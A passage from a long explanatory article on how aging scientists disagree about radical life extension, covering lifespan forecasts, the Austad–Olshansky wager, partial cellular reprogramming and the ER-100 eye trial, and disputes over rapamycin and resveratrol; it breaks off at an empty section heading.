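# How aging scientists disagree about near-term radical life extension

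## What each scientist predicts about human lifespan

Radical life extension means human lives far longer than any on record, such as 150 years, rather than a few extra healthy years. The current maximum lifespan is 122 years and 164 days, the verified age at which Jeanne Calment, a French woman, died in 1997. Biologists who study aging disagree about whether anyone alive today will live much longer than she did, and about how soon medicine could make that possible.

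Life expectancy, unlike maximum lifespan, is the average age at death that current death rates imply for a population. Steele (2026), in *Why we've already cured ageing (if you're under 50)*, puts it at 73.2 years worldwide in 2023 and just over 80 in rich countries. It can rise a long way without any change in the maximum. According to Aventine's May 2025 podcast episode *The Billion-Dollar Bet*, American life expectancy rose from 47 years in 1900 to over 77 in 2023, largely because far fewer children and young mothers died. Calment is still the only person known to have lived past 120.

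Healthspan is the number of years a person lives free of serious age-related disease. According to Friend (2025), *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It*, the average American dies at 77 after twelve years of bad health, which would put healthspan at about 65.

Geroscience researchers try to slow aging because they see its biology as a shared cause of many diseases. Most drugs target one disease. *Geroscience A Translational Review* (2025) gives the example of statins, which were associated with a 28 percent lower risk of cardiovascular events across 15 randomized trials. A geroscience drug would instead alter cellular processes that go wrong with age, in the hope of delaying stroke, heart failure, many cancers and dementia at once.

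Longevity escape velocity is the hypothetical point at which medicine adds more than one year to remaining life expectancy each year. Aubrey de Grey, a biomedical gerontologist, coined the phrase in 2004. Steele estimates the current gain at a couple of months per year, so progress would have to be about six times faster to reach that point.

### The forecasts

David Sinclair, a professor of genetics at Harvard Medical School, is the most optimistic of the scientists here. He has said in interviews that the first person to reach 150 is already alive. *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* (Max, August 2026) reported that he hopes to see widely available medicines that reverse "aspects of aging" within 20 years and, with luck, a treatment that restores the whole body. Sinclair has a commercial interest in the answer because he co-founded Life Biosciences, which began the first human trial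 of partial reprogramming in April 2026. This method briefly switches on some of the genes that turn adult cells into stem cells, so that the cells regain youthful features but keep their type.

Sinclair used to expect less. In *Escape Velocity*, de Grey (2004) described a radio debate in which Sinclair suggested that medicine could lengthen human life only modestly, by perhaps 30 percent. A 30 percent increase would extend an average life of 80 years to 104, and Calment's 122 years to 159. The same percentage can therefore sound modest or radical depending on the baseline, an ambiguity that also applies to Steven Austad's bet, discussed below.

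Altos Labs, probably the largest biotechnology start-up ever, also works on reprogramming cells. It began in 2022 with three billion dollars from investors, reportedly including Jeff Bezos. Its founding scientist, Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte, is much more guarded than Sinclair. The "hallmarks of aging" are a standard list of processes that go wrong with age, such as chronic inflammation and the shortening of the caps on chromosomes. Max asked Belmonte, who was 66, whether any of them would be reversible in his lifetime. Belmonte doubted it and guessed that it would take maybe 30 years. Altos's chief executive, Hal Barron, talks about moving medicine from treating disease to maintaining health, and gives no figure for lifespan. Sinclair finds this sort of talk evasive and calls it a "euphemism", because people who don't get sick, he says, don't die.

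Matt Kaeberlein, a biogerontologist who spent much of his career at the University of Washington, started the Dog Aging Project, a study of aging in pet dogs, and co-founded the preventive-health company Optispan. He thinks immortality is possible in principle, but he told Popular Mechanics, for *Is the Hack to Human Longevity Within Reach* (2023), that the field is "nowhere near dramatic increases in human longevity". In *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, an article on the Lifespan Research Institute's news site, he estimates that without treatments that alter aging, the limit is about 120 to 130 years for an individual and probably close to 100 for the average of a population. He also estimates that the average could rise by about two decades if everyone adopted healthy habits and lived in a healthy environment. That would be a large gain in the average but would leave the record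 lifespan roughly unchanged. Kaeberlein calls treatments aimed at aging itself "necessary, but not sufficient" for a significant rise in population lifespan beyond those limits, and he gives no date for such a rise.

Nir Barzilai directs the Institute for Aging Research at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine in New York and sits on the board of the American Federation for Aging Research (AFAR), a non-profit that funds the field. He has spent years trying to launch a large trial of a diabetes drug against several age-related diseases at once, but it still needed funding in September 2026, Weinreb (2026) reported in a Hebrew-language profile. He puts the maximum human lifespan at about 115 years today and declines to predict the future because it depends on how well treatments now in research work, Mikhail (2024) wrote in *Will you live to 150?*. Calment lived to 122, so his 115 has to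 be a statistical figure, with her as an extreme outlier. Barzilai is interested in the gap between that limit and the age of around 80 when people die, which he calls a "35-year window" in an interview excerpted in Briefly's *Nir Barzilai, gerontologist*. In October 2026 he told Giladi (2026), for the Hebrew-language *Longevity for the Masses*, that he wants people to live on in good health and then die one day without ever having needed a geriatrician.

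Only some of these forecasts include dates, and forecasts with dates have a poor record in this field. Friend writes that in the 1990s, after a single mutation had doubled the lifespan of a laboratory worm, the geroscientists Simon Melov and Gordon Lithgow wrote predictions on a bar napkin. Lithgow expected mammalian lifespans to double within five years, and Melov expected more than that. Melov now says that the five-to-ten-year horizon for huge breakthroughs "has never gotten any closer".

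### The Austad–Olshansky wager

Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham and AFAR's scientific director, has bet money on his forecast about human lifespan. He studies why some animals live much longer than others. At a small meeting in Los Angeles in 1999, a reporter asked when the first person would live to 150. Nobody wanted to answer, but Austad eventually blurted out that he thought that person was already alive.

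Austad's friend S. Jay Olshansky, who studies patterns of death in populations at the University of Illinois at Chicago, phoned to ask whether he could be serious. (Olshansky also has an outside interest, since AFAR (2025) lists him as co-founder and chief scientist of the company Lapetus Solutions.) They decided to bet. On 15 September 2000, The Herald reports, each man put $150 into an investment fund and signed a contract that pays out in 2150, so the money will realistically go to descendants. Austad wins if by then at least one person born in or before 2000 has lived to 150 and is "of sound mind". In 2016 they doubled the total stake to $600.

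Estimates of the final pot range from $200 million in The Herald to at least $1 billion from Olshansky. A small difference in the average annual return is enough to produce this gap, since about 9 percent yields the lower figure and a little over 10 percent yields the higher one.

Austad's reasoning in 1999 was simple. Restricting the diet of laboratory animals made them live 20 to 30 percent longer, the oldest human had reached 122, and 20 percent more than that is around 150. (It is 146. Reaching 150 takes 23 percent.)

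Olshansky accepts the sum but rejects the inference, because adding a year of life at 122 is far harder than adding one at 80. He argues that yearly death rates get close to 50 percent past age 100, and that it would take billions of centenarians to produce one person who outlives Calment. "Billions" looks too high, since at a flat 50 percent a year, a centenarian has about a one in four million chance of reaching 122. But at the same rate, the chance of reaching 150 is about one in 10^15, too small for any plausible number of centenarians to overcome. *Wanna Bet?*, McCann's early report of the bet, quoted Olshansky as saying that 130 is possible but that 150 is far beyond any current or anticipated medicine.

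Both men still held their positions in May 2025, when they spoke to Aventine. Austad pointed to about a dozen drugs that keep animals healthy and extend their lives by some 20 percent. One of them is rapamycin. In a 2014 study, mice that began taking it at nine months old, roughly a person's thirties, lived about 23 percent longer if male and 26 percent longer if female. Austad thinks at least one such treatment will work in people and dramatically change the course of human aging. Olshansky said that nobody knows how much a successful anti-aging drug would lengthen human life. He also objected that the drug would have to reach the rare person whose body could make it to 150, and that person may already have died in a car accident.

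Despite their bet, Olshansky and Austad both expect longer healthspans, and both think that curing diseases one at a time will add little to life expectancy. In 1990 Olshansky and colleagues calculated that if no American died of heart disease, life expectancy would rise by only about three years. Austad points out that since 2000, age-adjusted deaths from heart attack and stroke have fallen by over 30 percent and those from cancer by 20 percent, but life expectancy has risen only slightly.

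Austad and Olshansky disagree about how early anyone can know that a treatment works. Austad would accept a measured change in the rate of molecular aging over five years as a sign that people will live longer. He teases that Olshansky wants to wait until everyone who took the drug is dead.

### Olshansky's 2024 paper

In October 2024 Olshansky and three co-authors published "Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century" in *Nature Aging*. They define life extension as radical when life expectancy rises by about 0.3 years per calendar year, the pace that some demographers in the early 2000s expected to continue. This is a much milder standard than living to 150, and less than a third of the rate needed for longevity escape velocity.

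*The Probability of Us Living to Be Much Older?* (2024) examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the eight countries with the highest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. It found that gains in life expectancy had slowed markedly since 1990. At the death rates analyzed, 5.1 percent of women and 1.8 percent of men would survive to 100. Hong Kong had the highest shares, at 12.8 and 4.4 percent. According to the paper, the shares are unlikely ever to pass 15 percent for women and 5 percent for men. William Mair, a biologist of aging, noted in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that maximum lifespan did not change over the period.

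The paper also reports that deaths from all causes would have to fall by 20.3 percent to raise women's life expectancy from 88 to 89, and by 9.5 percent to raise men's from 82 to 83. It adds that a life expectancy of 110 would require curing or eliminating most major causes of death.

The critics object to the paper's title, but few of them dispute these numbers. De Grey objected that the data show what happens without a breakthrough against aging, and that the paper gives no basis for calling one implausible. He has a point, because no country was giving its population a drug against aging between 1990 and 2019, so death rates from those years cannot show what such a drug would do. The paper includes the caveat that its limits "are not brick walls for longevity". Austad called the paper compelling about the recent past but said it "changes nothing about our bet".

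The paper weakens any forecast that reaches very long lives by continuing the trend of the last century. Anyone who expects someone to live to 150 now has to expect a new kind of treatment.

### An illustration: lower risk or slower aging

A textbook formula shows how different that treatment would have to be. In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz observed that an adult's risk of death grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In humans it doubles about every eight years, a figure known as the mortality doubling time. Written out,

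h(t) = h0 · exp(bt)

where t is the number of years after age 30, h(t) is the yearly risk of death at that point, h0 is the risk at 30, and b sets how fast the risk grows. Take h0 = 0.0008, or eight deaths a year per 10,000 people, and a doubling time of eight years, which makes b = ln 2 / 8, or about 0.087.

The number of deaths at each age is the number of survivors times their risk of dying. This number rises at first because the risk is growing, then falls because few people are left. Deaths peak when h(t) equals b, at t = ln(b/h0)/b. With these values, t is 54, so the most common age at death is about 84.

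| Change, starting at age 30 | Most common age at death | Share of 30-year-olds who reach 150 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | effectively zero |
| Half the risk at every age | 92 | effectively zero |
| Half the rate of growth (risk doubles every 16 years) | 122 | about 4% |
| One three-hundredth of the risk at every age | 150 | about 37% |

Halving the risk of death at every age adds only eight years, because it delays everyone's risk by one doubling time. Moving the peak age of death from 84 to 150 this way would take a little over eight halvings, a roughly 300-fold cut in risk. Halving the rate at which risk grows with age does far more, because the benefit compounds with every year lived. Austad is referring to this kind of change when he talks about altering the slope of aging.

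These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. No treatment has halved the rate at which the risk of death grows with age in people. The formula also fits poorly at the oldest ages. FoundMyFitness' *Is there a limit to human longevity?* describes research in which the risk of death levels off at around 110. The formula only partly matches Olshansky's paper. A 9.5 percent cut in risk moves the peak by a little over one year, close to his result for men, but a 20.3 percent cut moves it by 2.6 years, whereas he and his colleagues found a one-year gain in women's life expectancy.

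### Why a bet on 2150 is not a bet on 2040

Austad and Olshansky agreed from the start that nobody would reach 150 without a breakthrough in geroscience. Austad expects one "probably by mid 21st century", when the youngest people who count for the wager will be 50. In the same illustration, if a treatment halves the rate at which the risk of death grows from that age on, the most common age at death among the people who take it rises to about 102. Roughly one in 2,500 of them reaches 150, and Austad needs only one person to do so to win the wager.

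He can therefore stand by the bet and still reject promises about the next decade or two, because his forecast doesn't require an unusual rise in life expectancy before 2050, and someone born in 2000 could not pass Calment's age until about 2122.

Austad's date is close to the others. Sinclair hopes for about 2046, and Belmonte guesses about 2056. They differ more over what will exist by then. Sinclair hopes for widely available medicines, while Austad expects a breakthrough that will allow at least one person to live to 150. Belmonte was answering a narrower question, whether even one hallmark of aging would be reversible.

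## Reprogramming old cells: Sinclair's trial and Altos Labs

Sinclair and Belmonte both build on a discovery from the mid-2000s. Max writes that Shinya Yamanaka, then at Kyoto University, wanted a supply of stem cells that didn't depend on embryos. He found that four genes, Oct4, Sox2, Klf4 and c-Myc, can return a mature cell almost to its embryonic state, from which it can become nearly any type of cell in the body. These genes encode proteins that biologists call the Yamanaka factors. Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize for the work in 2012.

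The factors are transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off. They change the epigenome, the chemical marks on and around DNA that help determine which genes a cell uses, without changing the DNA sequence. A skin cell and a nerve cell carry the same genes but have different marks. According to the review *How to Slow down the Ticking Clock*, the reset has two phases. In the first, genes switch on more or less at random, while the cell gains some marks that activate genes and loses some that silence them. In the second, the core stem-cell genes switch on in sequence, and the pattern of DNA methylation (methyl groups attached to the DNA) changes. By the end, the cell has lost its old identity and many of its signs of age.

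A reset does not repair faulty genes. The same review describes stem cells that researchers made from the cells of patients with Hutchinson-Gilford progeria, a rare genetic disease that resembles very early aging. The stem cells did not accumulate progerin, the abnormal protein that causes the disease, and their epigenetic marks looked normal. But progerin returned when the cells matured again.

### Why a full reset is dangerous in a body

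Researchers reprogram cells in a laboratory dish to erase their identity, but doing this in a living animal is dangerous. A liver cell that loses its identity stops doing its work, and stem cells in the wrong place can grow into teratomas, tumours that contain a jumble of tissues. Teratomas formed in several organs when researchers switched on all four factors in mice, according to *Partial cellular reprogramming*, a review of the field.

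The length of exposure mattered a great deal. *Transient transcription factor (OSKM) expression is key towards clinical translation* describes two experiments in which mice received a drug that switches on the factors. In one, mice given a high dose for a week had fewer tumours and deaths than mice given a fifth of that dose for longer. In the other, mice received the drug for four, five, six or seven days, and abnormal growths became more common with each extra day. Most animals treated for less than five days had none. Some pancreatic cells that had briefly lost their identity recovered it and made insulin again.

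Belmonte, then at the Salk Institute in San Diego, shortened the exposure further and repeated it. His group's 2016 study used mice with a progeria mutation, which are already senile at two months. According to *Rejuvenation by cell reprogramming*, the mice also carried the four Yamanaka genes, controlled by a switch that responds to doxycycline, a common antibiotic. The researchers put doxycycline in the drinking water two days a week.

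Treated mice lived a median of 24 weeks, a third longer than the 18 weeks of untreated mice, according to the review *Reprogramming*. Their kidneys, spleens, stomachs and hearts were in better condition, and the treatment caused no teratomas. But both groups died far younger than normal laboratory mice, which live for more than two years. They died of a disease caused by a single mutation, and easing that disease is not the same as slowing ordinary aging.

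Sinclair's group instead made the method safer by dropping c-Myc, the one of the four factors most closely tied to cell growth and cancer. The group used the other three, known together as OSK.

The two approaches have since converged. Sinclair's treatment also uses doxycycline to limit exposure, and Belmonte has also worked with OSK. In a later study he led, the three genes switched on only in cells where a gene associated with age and stress was active, according to *Cell reprogramming*. Progeria mice lived longer with that treatment too.

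### Sinclair's information theory of aging

Sinclair argues that reprogramming should work because cells age largely by losing epigenetic information. The genes stay mostly intact, but the marks that control which ones a cell uses get scrambled. He compares this to scratches on a CD, which make the music unreadable without removing it.

Harvard Medical School's *David Sinclair, A.O., Ph.D* describes the proposed mechanism. When DNA breaks, proteins that normally help maintain the epigenetic marks move to the break to help repair it. Over many breaks, these moves change which genes are active, and the cell gradually loses its identity. The theory also holds that each cell keeps a "backup copy" of its youthful marks, which OSK allows it to restore.

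If this is right, scrambling the marks should make a young animal old, and restoring them should make old cells work like young ones. Restoring them should also be possible in many tissues, because the same loss would be happening in all of them.

Sinclair's laboratory tested the first prediction with "ICE" mice, in which it could cause DNA breaks on demand. The breaks accelerated the epigenetic changes, and the mice developed signs of aging early. This supports the theory, but it doesn't show that the same process drives normal aging. DNA breaks could harm an animal in other ways, and many things that shorten life, such as progeria, don't cause normal aging.

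Nobody has found the backup copy either. Sinclair's group is searching for a molecule he calls the "observer", which would hold the record of a cell's earlier state. Yamanaka told Max that, besides epigenetic change, aging involves damage to the genome, the cell's energy supply and the surrounding tissue, and that future treatments will probably combine several approaches. On that view, even a perfect epigenetic reset would leave part of aging untreated, which matters a lot for anyone hoping to reach 150.

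### From mouse eyes to monkeys

The main evidence for the second prediction comes from a 2020 *Nature* paper by Sinclair's group. The researchers used a virus to carry OSK into the retinal ganglion cells of mice, the neurons whose long fibres form the optic nerve. In adult mammals, these fibres do not regrow after damage. The group crushed the nerve and kept OSK switched on for six weeks afterwards. Treated neurons survived the injury and regrew fibres towards the brain.

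The cells' methylation and gene activity also became more like those of younger cells, and the change in gene activity depended on the removal of methyl groups, as the theory predicts. Vision improved both in mice with a form of glaucoma and in old mice. The results in old mice are more relevant to aging, because genes that are active in the embryo might help a crushed nerve regrow without making the cell younger overall.

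The monkey evidence is harder to judge. At an ophthalmology meeting in 2024, Life Biosciences presented results from monkeys with an injury resembling NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Eyewire reported that the treatment produced OSK in the intended cells and gave "significant protection" against loss of visual function. Life Biosciences' *Optic Neuropathies and ER-100* adds that the injury altered DNA methylation and the treatment restored it. Sinclair told Max in 2026 that the primate data were still unpublished, so outside scientists cannot check the number of animals or the size of the effect. He has also described the monkey work as restoring sight, which is a stronger claim than protecting it.

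### Do normal old mice live longer?

None of the eye studies measured lifespan. When Belmonte's group gave the four factors to normal mice for up to ten months, several tissues shifted towards a younger chemical state, skin healed better, and no teratomas formed. But the study reported no lifespan data, according to *The long and winding road of reprogramming-induced rejuvenation*.

The best result so far comes from Cano Macip, Hasan and colleagues (2024), in *Gene Therapy-Mediated Partial Reprogramming Extends Lifespan and Reverses Age-Related Changes*. They delivered OSK throughout the bodies of 124-week-old male mice, which is very old for a mouse. The treated mice's median remaining lifespan was 109 percent longer than that of untreated mice.

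The 109 percent gain is in remaining life, which is short at that age. If, for illustration, an untreated mouse has ten weeks left at 124 weeks old, the gain gives it about 21 weeks. It dies at 145 weeks instead of 134, and its whole life is about 8 percent longer. That would still be impressive for a treatment that starts so late. Most of the authors work for Rejuvenate Bio, a company with an interest in the result, and the experiment included no females. Independent groups would need to repeat the work before it could support much of a forecast about people.

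### The ER-100 trial

ER-100 is the version of OSK that Life Biosciences is testing in people. A doctor injects it once into the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. As Lishchuk (2026) explains on the Russian science site N+1, ER-100 uses one modified virus to carry the three genes and a second to carry the gene for a control protein. This protein switches on the three genes only when the antibiotic doxycycline is present. Patients take doxycycline every day for eight weeks. They also take a steroid, in decreasing doses, to limit the immune reaction to the virus.

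Sinclair chose glaucoma partly for convenience. The eye is small and enclosed, and it has its own defences against inflammation. "The FDA loves enclosed spaces for safety reasons," he told Max, referring to the US drug regulator.

Life Biosciences' registration, *Evaluating ER-100 for Safety in People With Glaucoma*, provides for up to 12 patients with glaucoma and then up to six with NAION. Everyone receives the drug in one eye, and there is no control group. The trial mainly tests safety, although doctors also measure vision. At each new dose, one patient is treated first, and an independent board reviews at least 28 days of data before two more are treated. The company will track patients for up to five years.

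Accounts differ on when the first injection took place. Life Biosciences registered 2 March 2026 as the study's start date. Max describes an injection in Glendale, California, in April, with Sinclair watching. Life Biosciences (2026) announced the first treatment on 9 June without giving its date, and a later news report put the start of the trial in May and June. The 28-day wait may explain much of this, since if the first patient was treated in April, the next two could not have followed until May at the earliest.

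Park (2026) reported in *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People* that the company presented its first results in October at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's annual meeting. The results covered three glaucoma patients 56 days after they received the lowest dose. None had a serious side effect. The company attributed the milder side effects to the injection, the steroids or existing conditions. The safety board recommended tripling the dose for the next group.

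Two of the three patients also did better on a visual field test, in which a person stares at a fixed point and signals whenever a faint spot of light appears elsewhere. In both patients, at least 28 percent of the tested points improved by more than 4 decibels. A 4-decibel improvement means detecting a spot about 2.5 times dimmer than before.

### What three patients can show

Three patients can reveal little about safety beyond side effects that affect nearly everyone. If a drug seriously harmed one patient in five, there would be about a 51 percent chance that none of the first three would be affected. Even with all 18 patients, there would be about a 40 percent chance of missing a side effect that affects one in 20. Eight weeks is far too short to rule out cancer, so the five-year follow-up matters more for that risk.

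The vision results are more interesting but harder to interpret. Lost vision in glaucoma does not normally come back, so a large and lasting improvement would be difficult to dismiss even without a control group. But the visual field test depends on attention, and people can improve with practice. DeepTech (2026), in a Chinese-language article on the portal Ifeng, notes that the company has not released the full visual field maps, the average change across the field, the eye-chart results or the location of the improved points. The average is especially important because 28 percent of points could improve while others got worse.

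Repeat tests would show whether the same points stay better after the patients stop taking doxycycline. The untreated eye would also be a useful comparison, since practice and alertness should affect both eyes.

On a podcast in late November, Sinclair said he was allowed to call the results encouraging and nothing more, according to Griffin (2026) in *Dr. Sinclair, ER-100, SL-100, and Longevity for Bean*. He went further at a technology conference in Dubai in December, where Anadolu Ajansı's *Yapay zeka yaşlanma karşıtı ilacın geliştirilmesini hızlandırdı* quoted him in Turkish as saying that people would see again and had already started to.

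The October data do not support that wording. The trial accepts glaucoma patients only if they can read at least the 20/80 line of an eye chart with the eye to be treated, so these patients, including the man in Glendale, could see before treatment. The company has reported only that two people detected fainter lights at some points. Sinclair may have seen later results, but they can't count as evidence until the company publishes them.

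### Altos Labs and mesenchymal drift

Altos has far more money than Life Biosciences, which raised $80 million in 2026, and its stated aim is broader than any single condition. Altos Labs' *About* describes the mission as reversing "disease, injury and the disabilities that occur throughout life" by restoring the health of cells, and does not mention longer lives.

Belmonte thinks that the hallmarks of aging are connected by mesenchymal drift, a process in which specialised cells become more like fibroblasts, the cells that make connective tissue and help close wounds. Some drift is normal and useful after an injury, but too much leaves an organ with more scar-like tissue and fewer cells doing its work. Belmonte told Max that his team had examined more than 40 human diseases, and that drift could account for each of the hallmarks.

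His group published the idea in *Cell* in 2025, with data on gene activity in human tissues and experiments in which partial reprogramming reduced the drift. The human data are an advantage over work that rests only on mice, but they are correlations, and a diseased organ might develop scar-like tissue because it is failing. A stronger test would be to reduce the drift in patients and see whether their organs recover.

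Mesenchymal drift and Sinclair's theory are compatible, since both describe cells that lose their identity with age. Sinclair looks for the return of youthful epigenetic marks, but Belmonte can also check whether a treatment stops cells from turning into fibroblasts. At his laboratory, Belmonte showed Max skin from a 75-year-old woman before and after treatment with Yamanaka factors. The treated sample looked tidier, though not as orderly as skin from a 21-year-old.

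Belmonte hopes to make the factors more effective than ER-100 by genetically modifying them. When Max visited in May 2026, Belmonte was eager to begin a human trial but named no disease or date for one. He said the goal was to lay the basis for a future medicine rather than go after "one particular problem". His cautious estimate in 2016 that a human trial of reprogramming was ten years away proved accurate, as Sinclair's trial, the first, began in 2026.

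### Cancer and the rest of the body

Kaeberlein told Ledford (2026), in *World-first*, that reprogramming "has a big upside if it can be used safely in people", but that the technology is very early and "the potential for catastrophic side effects is high". He thinks the eye is a sensible place to start because a side effect there is less likely to kill the patient.

The main fear is that reprogramming will cause cancer. Leaving out c-Myc removes one known source of risk, but the other three factors can still make a cell start to lose its identity if they stay active too long. Johnny Kim, who studies regeneration at the German institute TRON, has warned that reprogramming a large organ such as the heart could also affect neighbouring cells and turn them cancerous.

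Sharon Rosenzweig-Lipson, chief scientific officer of Life Biosciences, replies that the doxycycline switch gives the company "a lot of control", because the genes turn off when the patient stops taking the drug. She also says the company has seen no serious adverse effects in rodents or monkeys. The switch is a good safeguard against further exposure, but it cannot undo a cancer that has already started. The trial excludes anyone who has had cancer in the past five years, apart from one common type of skin cancer.

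The eye is a safe place to start, but for the same reasons it is a poor guide to the rest of the body. Retinal ganglion cells do not divide, so they are much less likely to form tumours than cells in the gut, skin or blood, which divide constantly. A single injection can reach the retina, whereas a treatment for the whole body would have to reach some 200 cell types. A safe exposure for one type may be too long for another.

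Sinclair nevertheless thinks that what worked in mouse eyes should work elsewhere in the body. He has named hearing loss and liver disease as possible next targets, and says his laboratory has already rejuvenated brain, kidney and muscle tissue. Max reports that most researchers doubt one treatment could be so versatile. Sinclair now favours a pill over gene therapy for whole-body treatment, so a good result for ER-100 would not show that the pill was safe.

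His own company promises much less. Fortune (2026) describes its plan as a "staged approach" that begins with the eye. Rosenzweig-Lipson told Ledford that the company is working on "one age-related disease at a time" and is not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now. Its chief executive, Jerry McLaughlin, says it focuses on quality of life rather than length.

Pete Williams, a neurobiologist at the Centre for Eye Research Australia, welcomes a new approach to nerve damage but worries that a disaster in such a heavily promoted trial would set back the whole field. He also questions how much researchers could learn about aging from a success. Patients might see better even if their cells had not become younger in a way that would lengthen life, and researchers could not distinguish the two outcomes with a visual field test.

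## Proving that a treatment slows aging: Kaeberlein, Austad and Barzilai

Williams's doubt about the eye trial applies to any treatment for aging, because patients can get better without aging more slowly. The obvious check, measuring how long they live, takes too long. In a trial that enrolled healthy 50-year-olds, about half would still be alive after 30 years, whereas almost all the mice in an experiment die within three or four years.

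A surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters, would shorten the wait. Osteoporosis trials, for example, can measure bone density instead of fractures. Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects several trials to show that a change in the measurement reliably predicts the benefit. Aging has no accepted surrogate, and they think one is unlikely to emerge until a randomized trial has shown that some treatment works, so somebody has to run at least one long trial first.

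### A survey on what aging is

Researchers also disagree about what they are trying to measure. Gladyshev, Anderson and colleagues (2024), in *Disagreement on foundational principles of biological aging*, surveyed people at a 2022 research conference on aging and received 103 responses. About 30 percent of respondents were professors, and 47 percent were postdoctoral researchers or graduate students.

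No answer to any question received a majority. About 30 percent of respondents defined aging as a loss of function over time, which was the most common definition. A similar share named damage and other harmful changes as the cause, and six people wrote that they did not know. Asked when human aging begins, 22 percent chose age 20, 18 percent chose gastrulation (the stage when an embryo forms its first distinct layers) and 16.5 percent chose conception.

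These differences affect what each researcher would accept as proof. Between the ages of 20 and 25, a man's yearly risk of death does not rise, but molecular measures of age do. He is therefore aging only if aging is defined as molecular change rather than as a rising risk of death. A drug that altered only the molecular measures would count as a success under the molecular definition but achieve little under the other.

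The survey also included the forecast that average lifespan in developed countries will rise by ten years or more within 20 years. That is at least half a year per calendar year, well above the 0.3 years that Olshansky and his co-authors call radical. Thirty people disagreed with the forecast, and slightly more agreed. Professors tended to be less optimistic than younger researchers. Optimism is therefore common, at least among people who attend such conferences, although the sample is small.

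### The Interventions Testing Program

The US National Institute on Aging funds a strict test of aging drugs in mice, the Interventions Testing Program. Many laboratory mice come from inbred strains whose members are nearly identical and tend to die of the same few diseases. A drug that delays one strain's typical cancer can lengthen those animals' lives without slowing aging. The program therefore crosses four strains, so that every mouse is genetically unique. (One of the papers that its researchers cite for this rule is a 1994 article co-written by Austad.)

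Three laboratories, in Maine, Michigan and Texas, run each experiment at the same time. They use enough mice to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in average lifespan, even if one laboratory's data are lost. According to *Lifespan benefits for the combination of rapamycin plus acarbose and for captopril*, the program also tests products already sold to the public and publishes the results for every agent, including the failures.

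Its best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug doctors use to prevent transplant rejection. In *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice*, Harrison, Strong and colleagues (2009) added the drug to the food of mice that were 600 days old, roughly 60 in human years. Both sexes lived longer at all three sites.

| Gain from rapamycin started at 600 days | Males | Females |
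|---|---|---|
| Average lifespan | 9% | 13% |
| Average life remaining at 600 days | 28% | 38% |
| Age by which 90% had died | 9% | 14% |

The result for males is somewhat less certain. At two sites, the treated and untreated mice had eaten slightly different food before the drug started, and some groups of treated males already had a lower death rate. At the Maine site, where the food was the same, average male lifespan rose by only 5 percent.

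Harrison and colleagues did not claim to have proved that rapamycin slows aging. The treated mice died later and of much the same causes as untreated mice, which fits slower aging, but the drug also suppresses tumours. They wrote that proof would require slower age-related change in many organs and cell types. *Rapamycin-mediated mouse lifespan extension* later reported some evidence of this. Mice treated from nine months old had less age-related damage in the heart, liver and several other organs at 22 months.

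At least twelve other groups have since tested rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and *Bench to bedside*, a 2026 review, ranks it as the most reproducible drug of its kind. The OSK experiment in old mice produced a much larger gain in remaining life, 109 percent, but nobody has run a comparable test of that treatment.

### The resveratrol dispute

Much of the scepticism towards Sinclair goes back to resveratrol, a compound in red wine. In 2003, his group and the company BIOMOL reported in *Small Molecule Activators of Sirtuins Extend Saccharomyces cerevisiae Lifespan* (Howitz, Bitterman and colleagues) that resveratrol made yeast live up to 80 percent longer. They attributed the gain to Sir2, an enzyme that seemed to explain why yeast lives longer on fewer calories. Sir2 and a similar human enzyme, SIRT1, belong to a family called sirtuins.

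Sinclair told United Press International (2003) that it was too early to be sure of success, but he suggested that one pill might hold off "most of the diseases of the Western society". Leonard Guarente, the MIT biologist who had trained both Sinclair and Kaeberlein, hoped for effective drugs within ten years.

The dispute began over the test for SIRT1 activity. SIRT1 removes small chemical tags called acetyl groups from proteins. To measure how fast it works, researchers gave it a short piece of protein that carried an acetyl group and a fluorescent dye, which lights up once the acetyl group is gone. Adding resveratrol produced more light, as if the enzyme were working faster.

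In 2005 Kaeberlein and colleagues repeated the test with the same pieces of protein but without the dye, and resveratrol had no effect. It also had no detectable effect on Sir2 activity or lifespan in three yeast strains. *Mechanism of human SIRT1 activation by resveratrol* (2005), from a second laboratory, also found that the activation depended on the dye. One explanation was that resveratrol interacted with the dye, which living cells don't contain.

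GlaxoSmithKline still paid $720 million in 2008 for Sirtris, a company Sinclair had co-founded to develop drugs that activate sirtuins. NIH's *Resveratrol Found to Improve Health, But Not Longevity in Aging Mice* (2008) reported that resveratrol slowed some age-related decline in mice on a standard diet but did not lengthen their lives when they started it in middle age. An earlier study had found longer lives only in overweight mice. The Interventions Testing Program then tested two doses from 12 months of age and found no lifespan benefit, according to the University of Michigan's *Interventions Testing Program (ITP)* page.

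Hubbard, Gomes and colleagues (2013) gave Sinclair's answer on the chemistry in *Evidence for a Common Mechanism of SIRT1 Regulation by Allosteric Activators*. They argued that the bulky, water-repelling dye had stood in for amino acids with the same properties in some of SIRT1's natural targets. Sirtuin-activating compounds sped up the enzyme on undyed pieces of two such proteins, and on three of five others the group tried. Changing a single amino acid in SIRT1 weakened its response to 117 compounds. In cells with the altered enzyme, the compounds no longer boosted mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy.

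This is a serious reply, because a drug that only interacted with the dye should not depend on one amino acid in the enzyme. More than a third of the 30 authors worked for Sirtris, and Sinclair was a consultant to it, but other laboratories could repeat the experiments. Kaeberlein was right that the original test misled people about how generally resveratrol works, and Sinclair has good evidence that direct activation can happen. But the 2013 paper contains no lifespan data, so it doesn't change the evidence of failure in normal mice.

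### The dog-supplement dispute

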